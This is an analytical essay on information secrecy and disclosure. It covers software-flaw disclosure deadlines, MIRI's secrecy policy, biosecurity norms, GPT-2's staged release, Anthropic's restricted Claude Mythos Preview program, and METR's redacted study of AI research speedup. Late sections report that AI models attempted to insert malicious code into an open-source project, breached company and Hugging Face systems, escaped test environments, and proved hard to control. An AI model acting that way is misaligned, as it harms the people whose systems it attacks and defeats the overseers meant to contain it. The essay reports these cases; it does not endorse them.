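All these rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. By 2026 AI tools were finding so many flaws that volunteers who maintain open-source software struggled to keep up. Willy Tarreau, a maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said reports to the security list for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said the list was also getting daily duplicates, in which different people reported the same flaw, and that this had never happened before.

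The Linux kernel's maintainers changed their rules in response. Their reporting guide, *Security bugs*, now tells anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that handling them on a private list wastes everybody's time (reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). In effect, reporters should publish the bug immediately but withhold the code that triggers it.

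An experiment also supports this. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten cheaper models to find 95 flaws that their company's AI had already found in eight open-source projects. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and the ten together found 85. This was easier than a real search, because the models were told which files to examine. Because an AI had already found all 95, the experiment provides little evidence about flaws that only a skilled person would notice. The best model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript programs but only 28 of the 45 in programs written in C, the language of much basic infrastructure.

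None of this gives a yearly rate, and the effect of easier searching is hard to separate from the effect of more people searching. But r has almost certainly risen for flaws within reach of AI, as the two AI companies' cryptography findings also suggest. To illustrate a large rise, suppose someone else has an even chance of finding a flaw every three months (an invented figure). Then r is about 2.8, and the chance that the flaw is still unique is about 6% after a year and about one in a million after five years.

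AI also changes how much a single flaw is worth. According to TechSpot (2026), the number of flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Ablon and Bogart noted that if flaws are plentiful, disclosing one protects people only modestly, because an attacker can find another. But an agency also loses less by disclosing one, because it can find another too.

### Deadlines

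Private researchers often set a fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in products made by Google and other companies, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch and publishes the details if the maker misses the deadline. If the maker meets it, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets seven days.

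The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to estimate B or D for each flaw. It also stops makers from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by asking for more time. Makers seem to pay attention to deadlines. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) has data on flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, sent to makers from October 2025. Makers typically took around 100 days to fix them, and fixed only about a third within 90. The initiative's own limit is 120 days, so many makers may have been working to that deadline.

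Makers object that sticking to a fixed publication date can endanger users. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Some flaws are also much harder to fix than others. Project Zero itself held back the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown for about seven months, because chip makers and operating system companies had to work together to fix them.

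The hige number of AI reports has made even a 90-day deadline hard for volunteers to meet. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects with a 90-day limit, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams". A shorter deadline would give others less time to find the flaw, but if maintainers couldn't meet it, users would be left with a public flaw and no patch.

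An intelligence agency couldn't accept a 90-day limit without giving up most of the value of the flaws it holds. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days just to turn a flaw into a working tool, and operations take longer. The government could still set an expiry date, so that a flaw is disclosed to the software's maker after a fixed period unless a majority votes again to keep it secret. The charter requires a yearly review but sets no date for secrecy to end. For flaws that AI can find, even a year may be too long. At the invented rate of 2.8 a year, there would be a 94% chance that somebody else had the flaw before the board's first yearly review.

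## Secrecy by default at MIRI and among biosecurity researchers

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, decided to keep its research secret unless there was a strong reason to disclose it. Officials who review secret software flaws are supposed to follow the opposite rule. Many biosecurity researchers have a custom similar to MIRI's, but no written rule. MIRI and these researchers have no legal power to classify information, so they rely on people agreeing to keep quiet.

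### MIRI's reasons

MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are smarter than people to pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2017 its researchers began looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control than deep learning, the method behind most modern systems. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most of its results would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that a result would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

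Soares mainly worried that learning how to build a controllable AI might also help people build a more powerful one. Some safety ideas carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which makes results more reliable but doesn't make computers faster. But probability theory turned out to be central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought that it was very hard to predict what a given insight would lead to, and that finding out could take years.

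Soares's other reasons had less to do with danger. Researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas they might not be able to share safely. They reported thinking more freely in "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy also saved them time explaining half-formed ideas, and Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

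These are good reasons to keep early drafts private, but they would apply to almost any research and don't justify keeping a finished result secret. They also made the policy harder to test, because evidence that the research was harmless would address only one of the reasons.

Soares thought outsiders would lose little, because many of MIRI's existing readers had misunderstood its papers or seen little use in them. Those readers' reactions are weak evidence of what the few specialists who cared about the same problems would lose. He conceded that the policy would make it harder to work with those specialists, and called this a real drawback.

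### Secrets between colleagues

*a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that dangerous research would ideally be done by having the best researchers all join one organization that is open internally but closed to outsiders. The post's author thought MIRI had not met this ideal.

Accounts from former staff suggest that some of the secrecy was internal. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls being told not even to ask colleagues what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. She says she was also discouraged from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive. Commenters disputed other parts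 of her account, and she left before MIRI publicly announced the policy.

A rule against asking deliberately creates a hidden profile. If two researchers each hold half of an answer, only the executive can notice, and nobody else can catch it if the executive doesn't. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* describes a similar problem in the US government. As the nuclear stockpile grew after World War II, senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know how large it was. Later, the air force command that planned for nuclear war kept its intelligence from analysts who thought its strategy was flawed, which made their criticism easier to dismiss. The essay recommends debating secret ideas within the group and defining exactly what is secret.

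MIRI found the second recommendation hard to follow. Thomas Kwa joined a small team that Soares mentored from September 2022, and described it a year later in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the team, but could share their own as they saw fit. But the project aimed to teach them to think like Soares, so they could not easily tell whose idea was whose. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from. Kwa thought this strongly discouraged sharing.

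Soares also kept most of his technical ideas from the team. As Kwa understood it, Soares thought that good researchers could manage without them, and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Suppose that hearing the ideas would raise the team's chance of success by s and the chance of a harmful leak by q. If success is worth V and a leak does harm H, Soares should share only if

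sV > qH.

With invented values of 2% for s and 5% for q, and V set equal to H, he should keep quiet. Kwa drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the team's lack of progress. He reasoned that a stuck team needs more mentoring, which raises s, and that its own ideas are probably not dangerous. He also thought there was too little evidence for MIRI's theory of how a leak would happen, in which its way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up the company's work.

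### What secrecy cost MIRI

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

MIRI's leaders deserve credit for announcing the failure themselves, after about three years and while donors were still generous. But Soares described the approach only in outline, so outsiders couldn't help him work out why it had failed, and another group could unknowingly repeat it. MIRI did not publish its next strategy update until 2024.

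When Soares announced the policy, he listed the drawbacks he expected. The table compares them with later evidence. The hiring figures come from MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) and from what MIRI (2019) told donors that December.

| Cost Soares expected | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Harder to recruit researchers | Three more research staff by May 2019 than at the 2017 fundraiser; by December 2019 the team had doubled in two years |
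| Harder to raise money | About $6.4 million in contributions in 2020, and no formal winter fundraiser |
| Less scientific feedback | Kwa heard an outsider's main objections only late in his project |
| Slower progress for researchers elsewhere | Unknown |
| Effort of keeping secrets | Kwa's team faced long discussions before sharing an idea |

MIRI's recruitment and funding held up under the secrecy policy, although MIRI might have done better without it, and some of the growth came before the policy began. About two-thirds of MIRI's 2020 funding came from Open Philanthropy. A small donor would have had more trouble than Open Philanthropy in telling a group with valuable secrets from a group with nothing to publish.

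There is better evidence that secrecy deprived MIRI of useful criticism. Kwa says that when the team finally talked to an outside researcher, the researcher pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. Kwa thought the team should have worked openly until it started getting impressive results, then gone private. This would be risky if a breakthrough came all at once, but he considered that unlikely.

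Kwa also gives reasons for the failure that have little to do with secrecy: the team was inexperienced, the problems were very hard, and Soares met the team for only one week in six and was difficult to communicate with. Kwa's teammate Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He still judged the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and estimated that poor communication had made it about twice as slow. Another member, Peter Barnett, said the team often lost months on work that Soares did not think promising.

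The team would probably have failed anyway, but secrecy seems to have delayed the discovery that it was failing. The effect of secrecy on the research that began in 2017 is less clear. Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes of failure, and MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the approaches other researchers had published.

The danger was probably smaller than MIRI feared. In 2018 Soares wrote that the risk of speeding up AI mattered less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence it. Deep learning has since advanced AI very quickly. Soares had thought this possible but did not want a policy that was safe only if it happened.

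### Whose judgement do biosecurity researchers follow?

Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They often complain that junior researchers defer to senior ones whose reasons they may not hear. The juniors can copy conclusions about what is dangerous or worth working on but can't check them.

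80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* has 11 responses from biosecurity experts, some of them from effective altruism. One of them, Expert 7, shares much of this complaint. Expert 7 finds it hard to set priorities without a detailed picture of the threat, and thinks the problem is much worse for people one or two levels down. Expert 7 also says that a few people have gained a great deal of power by controlling hazardous information. Where Expert 7 can check these people's reasoning, Expert 7 finds too many mistakes to justify that much trust. Expert 7 suspects that they are also making serious mistakes about the secret threats, but can't identify those mistakes.

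Expert 3 had trouble even finding out what problem the field was trying to solve, and doubts that a few people with very similar backgrounds will solve it well. Expert 5 gives the example of companies that screen DNA orders. The government tells them only some of the sequences it worries about, so they may not recognize a dangerous order.

Other experts want more caution. Expert 11 worries that public warnings will give people ideas, and notes that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Expert 8 is also frustrated by the field's silence, and says much of it is diplomacy, since officials who hope to work with a country later avoid accusing it of having a weapons program.

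The experts disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Expert 9 argues that an adversary who can use new biology can already read the literature, while one without the skill will gain little from hearing that something is possible. Expert 5 thinks that exaggerated stories about garage-built plagues inspire more people than an honest account of how hard such weapons are to make. If Expert 11 is right, though, publicity could lead a capable person to start trying. Expert 4 admits having no good numbers on how likely anyone is to try.

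Most of the experts favor telling someone who can act on the danger. Expert 10 asks whether sharing is necessary to prompt action, and whether the listener has the power to act and can be discreet. Expert 11 would choose the audience just as carefully. Expert 9 would include more people, because governments won't fix a weakness they haven't heard of. Expert 9 also wants ethicists and policy specialists involved, as well as biologists.

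The evidence about both communities is testimony, and nobody has counted the errors that secrecy preserved or the attacks it prevented. People with a grievance may be more likely to write about it, but confidentiality promises may keep some of them quiet. 80,000 Hours interviewed people it considered trustworthy and established, all of them at least in mid-career, so a count of their answers on each side would be weak evidence about the field as a whole.

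### The case for silence first

One defence of these habits is that secrecy, unlike publication, can be reversed. Soares made a similar argument for MIRI's policy, which let its staff decide later what to release and to whom. But in practice, secrecy is reversible only if somebody revisits the decision. MIRI's default had no end date, and Soares expected that some delays might be very long.

Consulting a few trusted people before publishing also protects against one person's bad judgement. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, a single judge wrongly favors publication 16% of the time. If the judge consults two others and follows the majority, the error rate falls to

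3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 7%,

where p is that 16%. As with the panel of five, the gain disappears if everyone defers to the same senior colleague. To get much benefit from the practice, a researcher has to consult people who know enough of the reasoning to disagree.

### RAND's disclosure framework

In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose replacing informal judgement with a written five-step procedure. They developed it for the Meselson Center, the part of RAND that studies biological threats, but hope other institutions will adapt it. Open Philanthropy provided part of the funding.

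1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a short form, usually in under 30 minutes. If the project is unlikely to create or worsen an information hazard, the researcher can say so and skip the detailed risk questions. Otherwise the researcher describes the information, the possible harm, who might cause it and how to reduce the risk. The form also covers the benefits that secrecy would sacrifice.
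2. The center's leaders approve the project, ask for changes or stop it. In difficult cases they can convene a review board with experts from inside and outside the organization.
3. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the researchers complete a longer form in about an hour. They score the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers average and adjust the scores, then use a five-by-five grid to place the project in one of four risk groups.
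5. At the end, before publication, they repeat both forms to catch hazards that nobody expected. The leaders and the lead researcher then agree on what to release, with the board's advice if they have convened it.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
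| High | Proceed, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate group. Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone, especially for unlikely disasters, because it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower chance and 10,000 at the higher.

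The framework addresses the complaint about unexplained decisions fairly well, at least inside an organization that uses it. Every project goes through the same questions, and researchers have to write down their reasons, including the downsides of secrecy. A junior researcher could learn from the forms how senior colleagues think. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions keep a log of decisions and consider publishing anonymized cases or overall figures, which could show outsiders how often an institution withholds its findings.

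It does less to address the concentration of power that worries Expert 7. The leaders decide whether to convene the review board, and the board can only advise them, so even its outside members can't overrule a decision to keep something secret. No review is scheduled after the project ends, so a result could stay secret long after the danger has passed.

The forms also depend on what the researchers know. The California researchers would have entered their mistaken claim about the botulinum toxin on the form, and a review board without the strain could not have tested it. Atanda and colleagues tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects but report no evidence on whether the procedure leads to better decisions.

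Navaie's scheme for AI research has two safeguards that RAND's framework lacks: a date or condition for reviewing each restriction, and a second committee to hear challenges to it. Under this scheme, a junior researcher who thought a secret was unnecessary could appeal to people other than the leaders who approved it.

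## Restricted AI models: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

An AI company can withhold a working system as well as a written result. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it, adapt it and pass it on. If the company keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use the model over the internet, it can monitor their use and cut them off. OpenAI had to decide in 2019 how widely to share GPT-2, which wrote passable prose, and Anthropic had to decide in 2026 how widely to share Claude Mythos Preview, which was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

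### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue almost any opening for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It therefore released only a small version, but said it was not sure this was right. OpenAI knew that some researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

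OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-2 grew out of informal testing. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who remembered generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and alarming colleagues with the samples. Such impressions are a weak guide to how much harm a model will do. The employee also described a "symbolic" motive: to start changing publication habits before it really mattered. In January 2019, staff had also read a Google post about a related system that could generate long, realistic articles. They expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first.

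OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 in stages over nine months. The table lists each version's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and how credible people found its text in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
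| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. By the same reasoning, waiting from August to November can't have prevented much.

### What the partners and OpenAI found

Cornell and three other institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public had them. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could use the model, and found that further training on extremist writing made it produce consistent propaganda. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect the model's text.

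OpenAI's detector for machine-written text was right about 95% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written (an invented figure) and the detector were equally accurate on both kinds, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. At 99.9%, 91% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

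The partners gave OpenAI some outside review, but OpenAI set the conditions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the standard contract required partners to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

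OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. It monitored online forums that had spread disinformation before and saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but found no working tools. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. This was a small attention hazard, since the warning seems to have interested the people it was about. The researchers also acknowledged that states and skilled criminals are hard to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The monitoring therefore provides little evidence about the people most capable of misusing it.

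### The students who built their own

In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the computing cost at about $50,000, which Google covered. The students had not worked with language models before and wanted to show that withholding GPT-2 would not stop a determined attacker. They also argued that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions but had not succeeded. OpenAI complained that it could seldom find out how far other groups had got.

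By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Five in six months is 10 a year, and at that rate the chance that nobody would replicate the model within three months is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. These groups had OpenAI's paper to work from, and independent discovery would presumably have taken longer than copying.

Some reported copies may also have been poor. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would release a replica of GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. With OpenAI's help, he found that his replica was much weaker than the original. On one test of predicting text, where lower is better, it scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7. Leahy admitted in *Addendum* that he had assumed the same hardware and similar code would give the same result. A group deciding whether a secret is already out should check claims of replication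 before acting on them.

### Publicity or practice?

Critics immediately said OpenAI was seeking attention, and Packt Hub, a technology site, collected their reactions. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win for OpenAI", saying it let the company inflate its achievement, prevent replication and talk about saving the world. OpenAI had also given a few news outlets access to a demonstration while denying most researchers the full model.

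OpenAI itself later came close to agreeing that it had been too cautious. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that a 2025 OpenAI post described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the model's power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it. He thought the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release.

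OpenAI did want publicity, since a laboratory can't change a field's habits without being noticed. But it also did a good deal of dull work that drew little attention, such as negotiating contracts, publishing a template, and finishing the staged release after larger models had come out. It had said from the start that the decision might be wrong. The exercise was probably worthwhile as practice, because it showed how long such contracts take to negotiate and how little laboratories knew of each other's work, and it delayed other researchers by only a few months.

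The 2019 GPT-2 announcement was much less successful as a forecast of harm. By 2024, according to Willison (2024), anyone could train the smallest version of the model in 90 minutes for $20. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement and now works at Anthropic, said in an essay Willison quotes that the harms people predict do tend to happen, but that forecasters are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely.

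### When publication helps defenders

Many critics of the delay argued, as computer security researchers do, that attackers will get the knowledge anyway and defenders need it. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe described when this argument holds. (Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement.) Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves. It helps defenders if they would not have found the result either, an effective defense exists, and they can easily spread that defense. Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions, because a patch removes the flaw and many computers install patches automatically.

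AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People can't easily stop relying on voices to recognize each other. Detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening phone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. Defenders may also gain little from publication if they are companies like Facebook, whose own researchers could have made the same discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

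Their argument covers only misuse and protection against it, so a result that fails their test may still be worth publishing for its other benefits. The answer also depends on what a laboratory shares, because a finished model mostly helps people who could not afford to train one, while a new idea helps experts who could afford to.

Less convincingly, they tell researchers to ignore how likely someone else is to publish the same thing soon, and to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is sensible advice for people drafting a common rule, but a laboratory acting alone can't assume that others will follow the rule it would choose, as Szilard found in 1939.

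GPT-2 fits their account fairly well, since nobody could fix readers' credulity and the tools for detecting its text were not good enough. Mythos Preview is a harder case because it targeted software flaws, which defenders can usually fix. Telling a software maker about a flaw the model had found would help defenders, but giving everyone the model would also let attackers search for unfixed flaws.

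### Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that, unlike earlier models, the model could also write the code to exploit them. Anthropic had no plans for a general release. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first.

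Anthropic decided who those defenders would be. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Together they got up to $100 million of free use, an average of at most about $2 million each. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners used the model through Anthropic's servers or those of cloud companies, so they did not need a copy that could leak. Leaks are a real risk with staged releases. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer put it online for limited use.

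Outsiders could verify part of what Anthropic said. It published details of some flaws that the software's makers had already patched, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a hash of the full report. When Anthropic reveals the report, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which would show that the company had the report in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even real.

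Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before done this for a model it was not selling. The partners could judge the model for themselves, but Anthropic had given it to them free. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, thought restricting the model sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

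Some stronger outside evidence concerns a successor, Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and they included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. This is good evidence that such models can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how well Mythos Preview found flaws.

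The first group left out many of the organizations that most needed protection. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, for a total of around 200, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the project would have reached about 0.2%.

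### How access widened

Later models soon made the restriction on Mythos Preview outdated. An unofficial site, mythos.one, dates the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to June 9. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards for a general release of such abilities. The US government then ordered all access to both models suspended, but by September Anthropic was releasing updated versions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says the updates responded to complaints about cost, data sharing and a model that refused requests too readily.

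| Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview goes to 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come out |
| September 1 | OpenAI says it will soon release its Astra model broadly, with its strongest cyber abilities reserved for trusted testers |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5.1 |

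Anthropic took six months to move from a list of invited organizations to a program that any qualified professional could apply to. It had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over the work, but it was still running the program itself in October.

### A clearer danger and a more useful delay

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. It could point to real flaws in widely used software, while OpenAI had persuasive samples and a guess about what people would do with them. But nobody can tell from a model's dangerous ability how many attacks will follow, or count the attacks that the restriction prevented.

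The head start is harder to compare. In 2019 OpenAI had about six months before outsiders published a model of similar size. In 2026 Anthropic had almost no lead over its main competitor, since OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model in April. But OpenAI planned to offer that model only to a small set of companies, so it did not end the defenders' head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, defenders would have had 8 to 14 months from the April announcement. Restraint was easier in 2026 because only a few rich companies were close to building a comparable model, whereas in 2019 two students with donated computing could end the delay.

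Defenders also benefited more from the delay in 2026 than in 2019. GPT-2's partners learned about its biases, how readily people believed its text, and detecting its output, but they could not remove the danger. Within eight weeks of the April announcement, Glasswing's roughly 50 organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each. Those flaws still had to be fixed, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. Even before this, software makers had typically needed around 100 days to fix a reported flaw. So the restriction gave defenders useful time, but it may not have been enough for the slower organizations.

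Both companies had something to gain from restricting their models. OpenAI wanted influence over how the field published its work. Anthropic had more money at stake, because once their free credits ran out, its partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 for each million it produced. By September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and withholding a model as too dangerous also advertises the company that made it. The trade news site MeriTalk adds that Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials while fighting two legal disputes with the government. However, a general release would have brought in customers sooner, and the patched flaws were real.

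Commercial interest is probably a bigger problem when a company decides to lift a restriction, because the company is judging its own safeguards and loses sales for as long as it waits. In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. That same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded in its own 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Anthropic may have been right, but the conclusion would have been more convincing if neutral reviewers had reached it.

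### Models that never leave the company

A company can also keep a model entirely to itself. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system it called Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily for coding, data generation and largely autonomous work. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and said it routinely trained exploratory versions not intended for release.

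Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

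Anthropic's point is sound. Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from misusing it, unless they steal it, but doesn't limit what the model itself does. During testing, OpenAI's agents had already breached the company's own systems and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic and Meta had separately reported models escaping from restricted test environments.

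Releasing such a model would not necessarily be safer, since it would add misuse by outsiders to the dangers inside the company. The company can stop using a model that is too hard to control, or stop training more powerful ones, but it then gives up the benefits of using it. Internal models have helped find weaknesses in cryptography and speed up AI research, and the companies have withheld much of the evidence about both. The people deciding whether to keep an internal model running may therefore be the ones who gain most from it, and outsiders will have little basis for objecting.

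## Anthropic's redacted evidence on AI research speed, 2026

An AI company may find its unreleased models most useful for building their successors. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its conclusions in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Editors redact a virus paper to hide details from people who might misuse them, but Anthropic's redactions also hid evidence that the public could have used to judge the risks of the company's own work.

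### Why the pace matters

If AI does some of the work of improving AI, each model can help produce the next one sooner. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would keep improving themselves with little human help. Laws and safety tests don't automatically speed up to match. If a government took 18 months (an invented figure) to write a rule while AI advanced at twice its former pace, the rule would arrive after what used to be three years of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the delay between an advance inside a company and its public disclosure becomes the period that determines whether oversight happens.

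Evidence about the pace of AI research can also be an information hazard. If a company uses AI to double the speed of its research, describing the method would help competitors do the same, and everyone would have less time to make the results safe. Nate Soares had a similar worry when he made MIRI's research secret. News of the speedup alone might encourage rivals, but the details would help them more.

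### What METR could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

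METR got more access than it had expected, including forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

Those records mattered because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is much harder to make when the internal models are included.

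### How METR arrived at "about twice"

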